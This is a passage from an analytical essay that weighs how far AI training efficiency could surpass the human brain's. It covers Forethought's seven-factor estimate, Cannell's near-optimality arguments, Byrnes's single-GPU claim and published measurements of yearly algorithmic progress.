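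Byrnes also says he bases his low estimate of the computation AGI needs mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does, and only slightly on the brain's sample efficiency. Knoche's survey can't settle that question, because it covers only known methods. If the brain's lifetime total is near 10^24 FLOP, the brain learns from little data without using more computation than today's largest training runs, even counting all its replay. None of these trials has shown how to do the same in machine learning.

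## Arguments that software can become more efficient than the brain

The brain's efficiency is probably not a ceiling for software, because a brain has to grow from a genome, fit inside a skull and learn from whatever experiences one life provides. In Forethought's paper on the size of a software intelligence explosion, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden list seven ways a learner could do better and guess how much each would help.

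| Factor | Reasoning | Gain over the brain | In OOMs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too little data | A lifetime supplies far too little data for 10^14 synapses | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| Little relevant data | Experts spend most of their lives on things outside their field | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Data quality | Teaching material could be much better | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Biological constraints | Brains can't run some useful algorithms | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
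| Human variation | Some people are much more able than others | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better learning algorithms | Evolution searches blindly | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Coordination | People have to share ideas through language | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |

### Better data

The range for too little data comes from applying the Chinchilla formula to the brain. The upper half of the range assumes one data point per second of experience. At 100 per second, the saving would fall below the bottom of the range.

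Developers already match the size of a network to its data, so Forethought's hypothetical 10^28 FLOP system presumably doesn't have this handicap. If the brain's handicap is 4.5 OOMs, the high estimate, and the brain still trains 4 OOMs more efficiently than the system, the rest of its learning method must be 8.5 OOMs better. The experiments that gave people, animals and machines similar data showed no sign of a gap that large, which is a reason to doubt the 4.5 OOM estimate.

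For relevance, Forethought reasons that people do at most 8 hours of focused learning a day, while a machine could do 24. That gives the factor of 3, and time spent on subjects like poetry and history raises it. The true figure could be higher than 10. Someone who studies a field for 2,000 hours a year for ten years has spent about 8% of their first 30 years on it, which would make the factor 13. But some of the other 92% also helps them learn the field. Sleep seems to help memory, and studying anything depends on having learned to see, speak and reason.

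One argument is that better data would help AI learn more efficiently, just as people learn much faster from an outstanding teacher who has prepared the material carefully. AI could also provide examples of work better than any human's. Forethought separates data quality from relevance by applying the quality factor only to material that is already relevant. The two are hard to separate in practice, because leaving out irrelevant material is part of what makes a textbook good.

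Getting all three gains at once would also be difficult. A learner that used the brain's computation as the Chinchilla formula recommends would need about 1.4 trillion tokens, all relevant and well presented. Nobody has that much good material on AI research, so AI systems would have to write most of it. Writing it once, at the 10^11 FLOP per token that Mistral Large 4 uses, would take about a quarter as much computation as the training. Writing ten drafts of everything and keeping the best would take more than twice as much computation as the training.

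Replying to a comment on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's paper, Davidson said that one of the model's biggest weaknesses is that it doesn't account for data carefully. He added that internet text is badly suited to teaching real-world tasks, so AI systems with plenty of time might design much better courses.

### Better algorithms

Forethought gives three examples of biological constraints. Signals take time to cross the brain, so distant regions can't work together closely. The brain can't use the same weights in different places the way image-recognition networks do. And each synapse changes only according to what happens near it, while backpropagation adjusts each parameter using information from across the network.

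AI systems already share weights and use backpropagation, yet still appear to train less efficiently than the brain. These advantages would make AI more efficient than the brain only if developers could combine them with whatever the brain does well, and nobody knows whether they can. Forethought also mentions two reasons software might not surpass the brain. Computer chips have their own constraints, such as slow access to memory, and evolution shaped the brain's hardware and learning methods together, which engineers can't do if the hardware is fixed.

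The vaguest factor is better learning algorithms. Forethought points out that evolution often gets stuck with poor designs, such as a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up to end near where it started. The genome also limits how complicated the brain's learning algorithm can be, while an AI could write a far longer one. The giraffe's nerve is good evidence that evolution makes mistakes, but it isn't evidence of how large the mistakes in the brain's learning algorithm are. In the LessWrong comments, Davidson said that this factor stands for all other possible improvements and is "especially ungrounded". He added it because a reviewer pointed out that the list might leave something out.

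Forethought suggests that, in the limit, AI could write knowledge directly into a program instead of having the program learn it. But somebody has to acquire that knowledge first. A program that came with a trained model's parameters would need no training, so its training efficiency would be infinite. A limit on training efficiency therefore means little unless it excludes knowledge that earlier systems used computation to acquire.

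Gains from better coordination should be counted separately from gains in learning efficiency. AI systems might exchange the numbers inside their networks instead of words, and a team that did so could get more done, but its members wouldn't need less computation to learn. Forethought treats two doublings of the number of copies as equivalent to one doubling of training efficiency. At that rate, if better coordination were as useful as having ten times as many copies, it would be equivalent to making training about 3 times as efficient.

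### Differences between people

People's abilities differ a lot, even though their brains have much the same design. Forethought suggests that combining the best existing mutations, and making more changes of the same kind, might raise human intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. It estimates that doubling the computation in a lifetime's learning adds about 30 IQ points, so a gain of 100 points is equivalent to 2^(100/30), or about 10, times as much computation. The low end of the range, 3 times as much computation, corresponds to a gain of about 48 points.

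The link between brain size and intelligence gives a similar figure. Brain-scan studies generally find a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.4 between brain volume and IQ. If the correlation is 0.3, and one standard deviation is 10% in volume and 15 points in IQ, then a brain that is 10% larger goes with an IQ 4.5 points higher on average. Doubling the volume takes about seven such steps, so it would correspond to about 33 IQ points. The figure would be about 22 points with a correlation of 0.2 and 44 with a correlation of 0.4.

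Other writers convert compute to ability at quite different rates. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that each OOM of training compute adds 2 to 6 standard deviations of ability based on brain size, but only about 1 standard deviation based on AI models' results on programming and mathematics tests. The LessWrong post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* equates close to two OOMs of effective compute with about 90 IQ points, nearly the whole human range. The table converts these estimates to the same units.

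| Conversion | Standard deviations per OOM | Value of 100 IQ points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forethought | 6.6 | 1 OOM |
| Redwood Research, from brain size | 2 to 6 | 1.1 to 3.3 OOMs |
| *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* | About 3 | About 2.2 OOMs |
| Redwood Research, from AI results | About 1 | About 6.7 OOMs |

If extra computation adds little to intelligence, a given gain in intelligence is equivalent to a lot of computation. Forethought's conversion is therefore the most cautious in the table. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* is closer to Forethought's. It uses brain size and number of neurons to put the difference in computation between less and more able people at under 1 OOM.

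None of these conversions is reliable for a gain of 100 points. People with larger brains may have had better nutrition or other advantages that raise IQ directly. It takes 24 successive increases of 10% to get from an average brain to one ten times larger, while nearly everyone is within three such steps of the average. IQ is a ranking, and if scores followed the usual bell curve, only one person in 77 billion would score 200. That is nearly ten times the number of people alive, so there is nobody to compare such a person with.

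Still, a correlation of 0.3 means that brain size accounts for only 9% of the variation in IQ, so some brains probably get more out of a similar amount of computation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that although researchers vary only modestly in brain size and education, exceptional researchers in some fields can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers. Its evidence is mainly citation counts, which probably exaggerate the difference because famous researchers are cited more for similar work.

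This is decent evidence that an ordinary brain isn't the best possible learner. But some human brains already achieve part of the gain, since the best living researchers also learned with about 10^24 FLOP. Forethought's hypothetical system matches the average researcher at an AI company, so part of this factor is only the difference between average people and the best.

### Multiplying the ranges

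Multiplying the low ends of the seven ranges gives about 7,300 times, or 3.9 OOMs. Multiplying the high ends gives 9 × 10^13 times, or 14 OOMs. Forethought lowers the upper estimate to 10 OOMs because 14 "seems extremely high" and because some gains may be counted twice.

The history of the 10 OOM figure suggests that it is a judgement rather than a calculation. The first version of the paper put the high total at 12 OOMs, until a commenter on LessWrong added up the ranges and got 14. Davidson corrected the total but kept the 10, so the reduction grew from 2 OOMs to 4 without any new reason.

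The same commenter doubted that 14 was so extreme, and pointed out that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced. He estimated that physical limits would allow computers to become about 6 OOMs more energy efficient than the brain. That is a fair answer about hardware, but a limit on energy use doesn't show how much better a learning algorithm could be.

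Even without a reduction, all seven factors are unlikely to be at the top of their ranges together. If the factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, measured in OOMs, the total averages 8.9 OOMs, with a 90% range of about 6.6 to 11.3, and exceeds 10 in a little under a quarter of cases. (This is a new calculation from Forethought's ranges.) Two thirds of the variance comes from one factor, too little data.

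The factors probably aren't independent. If the people who supplied the guesses were too optimistic about one kind of improvement, they were probably too optimistic about others. With perfect correlation, the 90% range would be 4.4 to 13.4 OOMs, but the average would stay the same. Correcting for double counting would lower the average. The next table shows the effect of removing the most doubtful factors one at a time.

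| Factors included | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seven | 3.9 OOMs | 8.9 OOMs | 14.0 OOMs |
| Without coordination | 3.4 OOMs | 8.2 OOMs | 13.0 OOMs |
| Also treating relevance as part of data quality | 2.9 OOMs | 7.4 OOMs | 12.0 OOMs |
| Also without the gain from more data | 1.9 OOMs | 4.4 OOMs | 7.0 OOMs |

The last row leaves out all of the gain from more data. This probably goes too far, since the brain may well be somewhat undertrained, but it shows how much of the total depends on applying a formula for language models to the brain.

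### More capability or less computation

Forethought's 4 to 10 OOMs are an upward limit, which is a limit on how much capability can increase with training computation fixed. A downward limit would be on how much computation can be reduced with capability fixed. Suppose teaching material became 300 times better. In the downward direction, a student would need only 33 hours to learn what used to take 10,000. In the upward direction, a student who still studied for 10,000 hours would become as good as someone who had studied ordinary material for 3 million hours, or 1,500 years of full-time work.

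Forethought expects the downward limit, the least computation that could train a human-level AI, to be much closer. For example, nobody could train one with the computation GPT-4 uses to run its network once. Training computation can't fall many orders of magnitude below the brain's 10^24 FLOP before it becomes absurdly small.

| Reduction from the brain | Training computation left | Roughly equal to |
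| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 OOMs | 10^20 FLOP | 28 hours of brain activity |
| 10 OOMs | 10^14 FLOP | A tenth of a second of brain activity |
| 14 OOMs | 10^10 FLOP | A tenth of what Mistral Large 4 uses for one token |

The computation needed for practice may stop the decline much earlier. If becoming a good researcher takes 1,000 eight-hour days of practice, and the learner runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, the practice alone takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, which is only 3.5 OOMs below the brain. A learner could go lower only by needing less practice or running at fewer FLOP/s while practising.

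An upward limit has no such floor, but it is harder to measure. A gain of 10 OOMs means the learner becomes as capable as a brain that had used 10^34 FLOP, which would take 300 billion years at normal speed. Nobody knows what such a brain could do. It might stop improving after a few centuries. Even a slightly more capable learner would then count as an unlimited gain, because no amount of extra brain time could match it.

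The direction of the calculation also affects the largest factor, the 4.5 OOMs that Forethought attributes to too little data. Forethought calculated this figure downward. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the upward figure depends on whether the better-trained brain is also larger. The target is Chinchilla's loss, which the brain's computation could reach if well allocated. A network with the brain's 10^14 synapses would need about 210 lifetimes of data to reach that loss, which takes 2.3 OOMs more computation. If the network also grew in proportion to its data, the total increase would be about 4.6 OOMs. So even if the formula applied perfectly to brains, the upward gain could be either half the downward gain or about equal to it.

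### How well supported the ranges are

The main criticism in the LessWrong comments is that the paper doesn't explain the size of its ranges. One commenter asked why better learning algorithms should give a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits hardly restrict the answer. Davidson largely agreed. In his reply, which appears in full on another copy of Forethought's paper, he said that a much wider range would be reasonable and that he had probably underestimated the uncertainty. He thought a week of research and expert interviews could improve the estimates substantially.

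He also argued that the process was informative because the people he consulted could have failed to think of any large improvements, but they thought of several. That is some evidence that the brain isn't the limit, but people can often name an improvement without any idea how large it is. Six of the seven factors have a low end of 3, so the low-end total mostly reflects the number of factors. An eighth factor with the same low end would add half an OOM. None of the ranges allows for a factor bringing no gain.

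Other papers that put the limit far beyond the brain don't add much independent support. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls such a limit likely and cites Forethought's note on physical limits, which takes its 4 to 10 OOMs from Davidson and Houlden. Its reasons also overlap with theirs. It says that brains can't share weights and are drastically undertrained, and it estimates that learning with the best use of computation would take about 10,000 times as much data as a person sees in a lifetime.

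That estimate fits badly with Forethought's. Chinchilla's ratio would call for 10,000 times as much data as a lifetime supplies only if a person took in about 200 data points per second instead of one, and at that rate better allocation would save almost nothing. However, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes only that the best learning and inference algorithms on equally powerful hardware would probably be "far beyond 10x" as efficient as a brain for most tasks.

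It also gives a reason missing from Forethought's list, that people can't connect their brains directly to computer tools. This matters a great deal for some tasks. Someone who takes 100 seconds to multiply two eight-digit numbers on paper uses about 10^17 FLOP of brain activity, while a chip can do it in one operation. Software is already about 17 OOMs more efficient than the brain at this task because people worked out exactly how multiplication works and built machines to do it, but nobody has a comparable understanding of how to learn to do research.

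## Arguments that software will stop short of the brain's efficiency

A human brain reaches adult skill with about 10^24 FLOP, but AI software running on computer chips might never match that. The chips might not suit the brain's methods, which would be a limit in principle until the hardware changed. Researchers might also never find those methods, which would stop progress in practice, though one good idea could restart it. A separate argument is that the brain is already close to the best possible learner, in which case software could still match the brain's efficiency but couldn't greatly exceed it.

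### Learning on the wrong kind of chip

Evolution shaped the brain's way of learning and its tissue together, while AI has to run on chips that, unlike synapses, fetch each parameter from a separate memory. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI and neuroscience, says a high-end chip can do roughly 10^15 FLOP/s but only about 10^12 memory operations per second, or 1,000 FLOP per fetch. Running a network on one example takes 2 FLOP per parameter, so a chip that handled one example at a time would be idle 99.8% of the time. To stay busy, it would need to process about 500 examples with each fetch. Each experience can change a brain before the next one arrives, so brains don't learn in batches.

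Sparse activity makes the problem worse. Suppose each example uses only 1% of the parameters, a different 1% each time. In a batch of 500, at least one example will use nearly every parameter, so the chip still has to fetch almost all of them, and doing a hundredth of the arithmetic saves almost no time. Cannell uses the same factor of 100 when he treats the brain's 10^14 sparse operations per second as equivalent to perhaps 10^16 FLOP/s on a chip. He estimates training a comparable network on graphics chips would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. If the top of that range is right, the mismatch would remove 2 of the 4 OOMs between the brain and Forethought's hypothetical 10^28 FLOP system.

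Engineers can recover some of the loss by redesigning the algorithm. In a 2022 essay on brain efficiency, Cannell calculated that a brain-sized network would need about 1,000 graphics chips just for its memory. Those chips could then run about 1,000 copies at the brain's speed, all of them training one shared set of parameters. Together the copies would get through 30 years of experience in 11 days. (Cannell allows about a month, at a cost of about $1 million.)

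This works only if 1,000 copies with short lives together learn as much as one copy with a long life. That seems plausible for learning to see or read, but less so for learning to run a research project. Each copy would have at most 11 days to see how its decisions turned out, unless it lived in a faster simulated world. Large batches may also waste data. When Kim and colleagues trained models on mathematical text, smaller batches gave better results from the same tokens.

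Mixture-of-experts models recover some of the benefit of sparsity by grouping parameters into blocks that the chip uses together. Nobody knows whether the brain's activity could be arranged in blocks like this without losing whatever makes the brain learn well.

Programmers have also found ways around small memories. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) describes software that can train or fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters on a gaming card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The software discards some intermediate results and recalculates them later, and moves other data off the card until it is needed. Both methods make up for missing memory with extra computation or data transfer, so they don't remove the mismatch.

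Chips can also run long chains of calculation that would take a brain far too long, because a chip completes about a billion steps a second, while a neuron fires at most about 1,000 times. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that this should let a skilled designer build general intelligence with fewer total operations. Cannell replies that a chip with 100 billion transistors wastes nearly all of them if it does one thing at a time. That is a good objection to purely sequential programs, but a program could do most of its work in parallel and use long chains only where they help. The best algorithm for a chip may therefore be very different from the brain's, and learning could take less computation than imitating a brain on a chip.

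### Cannell's case that the brain is nearly optimal

Cannell's 2022 essay makes claims about the brain's energy use, circuits and learning, and some are backed by much better evidence than others.

The energy claim has the most detailed support. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 0.02 electronvolts of heat, but Cannell says a switch needs about 1 electronvolt to be reliable. Signals in ordinary wires also lose energy along every nanometre. He estimates that the brain has about a billion metres of wiring, and that sending signals through it at 10 bits per second would take about 1 watt. He estimates another 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses. Since he puts the brain's power use at about 10 watts, he concludes that a brain of that size is within about one order of magnitude of the limit. Yudkowsky had put the gap at nearly six orders of magnitude.

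In *The brain is not close to thermodynamic limits*, LessWrong writer DaemonicSigil disputes Cannell's physics. In principle, a computer can recover most of the energy it uses to represent a bit and lose only 0.02 electronvolts. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers would then need less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's 6,000. Moving a bit needn't use any energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any.

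Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which don't recover that energy, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. The post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* calls the rebuttal unconvincing because it relies on exotic machines that might never be practical.

Experts also disagree about how efficient the brain is likely to be. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the minimum heat that physics requires. Some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) presents the opposite view, that an organ that uses so much energy has probably evolved to be highly efficient. Both views could be right if the brain is efficient for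 a machine of its kind but far from the physical limit.

None of this limits software, because better software reduces the number of operations a task takes, not the energy each one needs. For example, adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one by one takes about a million additions, but multiplying 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and halving the result gives the same sum in two operations. The shorter method would save the same share of the energy even on a chip already at the physical limit. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post similarly objected that nobody expects to improve a chip's thermodynamics by rewriting the code that runs on it. Cannell replied that he also had a software argument, which he called "softer and less quantitative".

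People can recognise what they see in a tenth of a second to a second. A step from one brain area to the next takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition takes only about 10 to 100 steps. Cannell infers that the brain's circuits for vision are nearly as short as possible, and that its circuits for other tasks probably are too, because the cortex has much the same design throughout.

But a circuit with few steps can still do an enormous amount of work. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a programmer who has only two clock cycles to calculate a sine must store a giant table of answers, while one who has 200 can use a short formula and almost no memory. The brain's slow neurons may have forced it to use the equivalent of giant tables. So its short visual circuits don't show that the brain uses few operations, and they are even weaker evidence about how people reason.

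Even in Cannell's account, the evidence about learning is mixed. He finds that AI has roughly matched people's data efficiency in vision but a large gap remains in language. He estimates that a professional Go player plays 40,000 games in ten years and that AlphaZero needed about as many to reach champion level.

Cannell's figures for AlphaZero are inconsistent, however. He gives a total of 4 million positions, but he also describes 100,000 updates of about 4,000 positions each, which makes 400 million. At the 100 positions per game he assumes elsewhere, the larger figure equals 4 million games, 100 times as many as the professional played. The difference would be smaller if the program reused some positions, as it may have. Cannell also thinks that people learn more from each position they imagine than AlphaZero did. He concludes that AI probably still has more to learn from the brain about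 learning than the other way round.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* also argues from evolution. Several separate lineages evolved similar brains over hundreds of millions of years, and AI researchers then arrived at neural networks too. It concludes that nobody is likely to suddenly find a design that is many orders of magnitude better.

This is decent evidence that neural networks are a good kind of learner. But the brain and GPT-3 are both neural networks, and GPT-3 needed about 1,000 times as many words as even a heavy reader takes in by age 20, so neural networks can differ greatly in how much data they need. In the discussion of DaemonicSigil's post, one commenter cited the large differences in ability between people as evidence that the brain's software isn't near its limit. Cannell replied that small differences in hardware are multiplied by differences in experience.

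Even if Cannell is right about everything, today's AI could still improve. Under his range of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, a system that took 10^28 FLOP to train could be trained with 2 to 4 orders of magnitude less compute. He argues mainly against gains far beyond the brain, and against getting them within days or weeks.

### The cost of finding the algorithm

An algorithm as efficient as the brain's could exist but take too much computation to find. About 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had used 10^24 FLOP, which is an overestimate because many died young, the computation involved in testing brain designs through human evolution would total 10^35 FLOP. A company with 10^21 FLOP/s, like the one in Forethought's example, would need about 3 million years to match that. This total excludes the hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution before humans.

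The usual reply is that engineers have more to guide their search than natural selection did. Each lifetime provides natural selection with very little information, mainly the number of surviving offspring, which depends heavily on luck. An engineer can watch a network's errors fall during training, test one part at a time and stop a bad run early. Engineers can also combine ideas from unrelated projects, while most animals inherit genes only from their own species. Finally, engineers can study the brain, a working example of what they are looking for.

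They also don't need as much compute as evolution used. The same company could run about 30,000 tests a year at 10^24 FLOP each, 300 at 10^26, or only three at 10^28. Early tests of a promising idea can be far smaller than any of these. In a LessWrong discussion of whether a new approach could soon replace language models, one participant doubted it because neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm. Another replied that experiments on the scale of a human lifetime have only recently become cheap. He put the price of 3 × 10^23 FLOP at about $200,000 and expected it to fall to about $30,000 in five years.

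Both points seem right, but for different kinds of algorithm. Tests that use little compute will help a lot if a better method shows its advantage in small networks, but they could mislead researchers if the advantage appears only at large scale. Another participant in that discussion said that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, didn't beat older convolutional networks at vision until the tasks became hard enough. Branwen's catapulting method would be an extreme case, because he expects it to look bad until near the end of a very large training run.

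Progress can also reduce the computation needed to search for better algorithms. If a new algorithm needs a tenth of the computation to reach a given level, a company can run ten times as many tests at that level with the same chips. The saving doesn't fully carry over to more capable systems, because a single test of one may need all of those chips.

Cannell thinks people explore software quickly, citing video-game programmers, who get a new generation of hardware every few years and soon discover nearly everything it can do. If AI research worked the same way, the effort of searching for better software would be a minor obstacle, but the long-run gains would also be small. A weakness of the comparison is that game programmers usually know what they want to draw and which calculations would draw it, while nobody knows which calculations would make a machine learn like a person.

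A search that has stalled for years is weak evidence of where the limit is, and may not even be a good guide to the following year. A commenter on Knoche's LessWrong post noted that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers became a central part of training every frontier model during 2025. A brain-like algorithm might spread as fast once somebody had a working prototype, though inventing one could take decades.

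### Whether one graphics card could be enough

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes revisits an old scenario in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time. He expects human-level AI to need something like one gaming graphics card, even for training from scratch. This goes much further than his earlier estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, which covered running such a system but not training it. There he gave a 75% chance that a gaming PC from January 2023 could run it at human speed, assuming that people already knew how to build it and had spent a few years making it more efficient.

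The table shows how long an RTX 4090, the card he had in mind, would take to do various amounts of training at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Less precise arithmetic would be several times faster.

| Training computation | Basis | Time on one card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 FLOP | Top of Cannell's range | 38,000 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | Usual estimate for the brain | 380 years |
| 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP | 30 years at 10^14 FLOP/s, Byrnes's upper bound for running an AGI | 36 years |
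| 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP | What the card can do in a year | 1 year |

For one card to finish training in a year, the algorithm would have to use about 400 times less computation than the usual estimate for the brain. Even if the brain runs at only 10^14 FLOP/s, the algorithm would have to use 36 times less computation than the brain does over a 30-year upbringing. Byrnes's figure therefore implies that software will be far more efficient than the brain, unless he would accept a training run lasting decades.

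Knoche's estimate differs from this partly because he thinks the network must be larger. He estimates that training would take at least 1,000 times as much computation as the best consumer card can provide. Byrnes argues that what an adult has learned would fit in 12.5 gigabytes, or 12.5 billion parameters at one byte each. Knoche counts one parameter for each of the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses, though he says it is unclear how many parameters a synapse is really equivalent to. Schultheis and Alistarh report that four RTX 4090s can train a model with 32 billion parameters. At 8 billion parameters per card, Byrnes's network would need two cards and Knoche's about 19,000.

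They also disagree about whether an important algorithm is missing. Byrnes thinks so, while Knoche expects the few missing ideas, especially about training good world models, to resemble existing methods, which mostly save data by using more computation. If Byrnes is right that the missing method is very different, the amount of computation today's methods need is weak evidence of how much it would need. But a method nobody has found can't yet provide much evidence for a low estimate either.

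Knoche is much less confident about how much computing power a trained system needs to run, and thinks an AGI-level model might fit on a consumer card even if its training needed far more. His minimum for training also doesn't rule out software that comes within a factor of three of the brain's efficiency. A thousand RTX 4090s running for a year could do about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.6 times the usual estimate for a human upbringing.

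## What past algorithmic progress shows about the distance left

Researchers have measured how fast AI software improves, so we can compare the room for improvement that forecasters claim with a typical year's progress. Researchers usually track training compute efficiency by picking a level of performance and recording how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. They call this fall algorithmic progress, although part of it may come from better training data.

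### Estimates of the yearly gain

The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023 (95% range 5 to 14 months). That is nearly a threefold fall each year. The paper fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token becomes more effective every year, using about 230 models with published results on the same few collections of text.

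Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of performance. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. To separate software from compute, they had to know how much extra compute raises the score when the software stays the same. They estimated this from three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. On average, 2.7 times as much compute (a factor of e) added 0.168 points. The scores of leading models rose by 0.297 points a year more than their extra compute could explain, so the yearly gain in efficiency was:

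e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The range is 1 to 50, mainly because the Llama families give different estimates. The first two imply gains of 4 or 5 times a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20 times. Each family has only four models.

The highest estimates are for catching up with a level that another model has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, looks at models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of 12 scores on a general index, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on the weighted average. Individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some connect only two or three models. The paper's overall estimate is 20-fold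 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

Matching an existing model is easier than being the first to reach its level, partly because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Recent models also reason for longer before they answer, which raises their scores without additional training. The 16-fold and 60-fold figures therefore probably overstate how fast the cost of training the first human-level system would fall.

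Anson Ho, who worked on both earlier estimates, gives a best guess of 10 times a year in Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He admits that the evidence is poor. His 2024 analysis assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time, and the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that without this assumption the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

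### Gains that appear only at large scale

These estimates also assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small networks with and without the main inventions of the past decade. They started from the LSTM, a type of network that developers used for language before transformers. Together, the changes they tested made training a small network 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times they would have predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

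The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the networks improved, from about 8-fold at a weak level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance of parameters and data (Chinchilla) | 3.7 times |
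| Everything else they included | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude. The total gain is equivalent to improving by a factor of about 2.1 each year. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, the same changes might give only a 20-fold gain.

This means a developer can appear to make software progress just by buying more chips. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a company used the same mixture-of-experts design every year and only increased its training budget, its efficiency compared with an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. It would stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

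If hardware stopped growing, that kind of progress would stop too. The company would keep the savings it already had, but it would need new ideas to get more. Finding them might also be harder. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

Ho and colleagues' figures are more encouraging for progress on fixed hardware. If the gains from better software don't depend on scale, they would raise the capability score by about 0.3 points a year with no increase in training compute, compared with the 0.55 points a year that leading models have gained. At 0.3 points a year, an improvement like the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would take almost two years.

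The case for scale dependence is far from settled. Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate over at least four orders of magnitude of compute. Ho cites a gain of over 20,000 times from the same line of work, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, which shows how sensitive the total is to the method. He also points out that models improved a lot in the year before he wrote, even though training compute grew little, which scale-dependent methods can't easily explain.

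### Better data

Ho thinks better data explains tenfold yearly gains in training efficiency more easily than better model designs do. At that rate, training would have become a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Their training data differs much more, because developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered text, synthetic examples and exercises aimed at particular tasks. The largest companies spend billions of dollars on data.

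There is some direct evidence of how much data quality helps. The programmer Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 model's score on one test with under 30 billion tokens of filtered educational text, compared with about 100 billion for the original. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a LessWrong post by Gundlach or one of his co-authors, says that better text doesn't explain the whole difference. OpenAI probably repeated its data many times and may have chosen a poor balance between model size and data. The post gives a rough guess of a 2- to 4-fold gain from quality alone. Some of the gain may also come from the educational text resembling the test more closely.

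Progress from better data could continue on fixed hardware, since a better set of exercises doesn't need a bigger training run, though some of the chips would have to produce and check the exercises. But better data doesn't improve the learning algorithm itself, just as a student who gets a better textbook learns more in a year without becoming a better learner. If most past progress came from data, the yearly rates may greatly overstate how far AI's learning algorithms have moved towards the brain's efficiency.

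### Whether sample efficiency has improved

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says it isn't clear that training has become much more sample efficient over the last few years. He thinks models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. As evidence, he notes that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but can't copy a company's private training methods that way.

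That is weak evidence because training methods spread too. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that the Muon optimizer went from a public contest into large models such as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

The same contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, provides one of the better measurements of sample efficiency. Since 2024, entrants have competed to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The training text must come from a fixed source, and the network can use at most about 124 million parameters per token. According to the LessWrong post, training has become roughly 30 times more efficient than with a GPT-2-style baseline, and nearly all of the saving came from doing fewer operations. Because the number of parameters per token is capped, most of that saving presumably came from training on fewer tokens.

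A 30-fold gain from 2019 to 2026 is about 1.6-fold a year. That is slower than the other estimates, but it is a real improvement in learning from the same kind of text. Some of the gain won't carry over to larger models, because entrants tune their methods closely to this one task. The contest's founder has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale.

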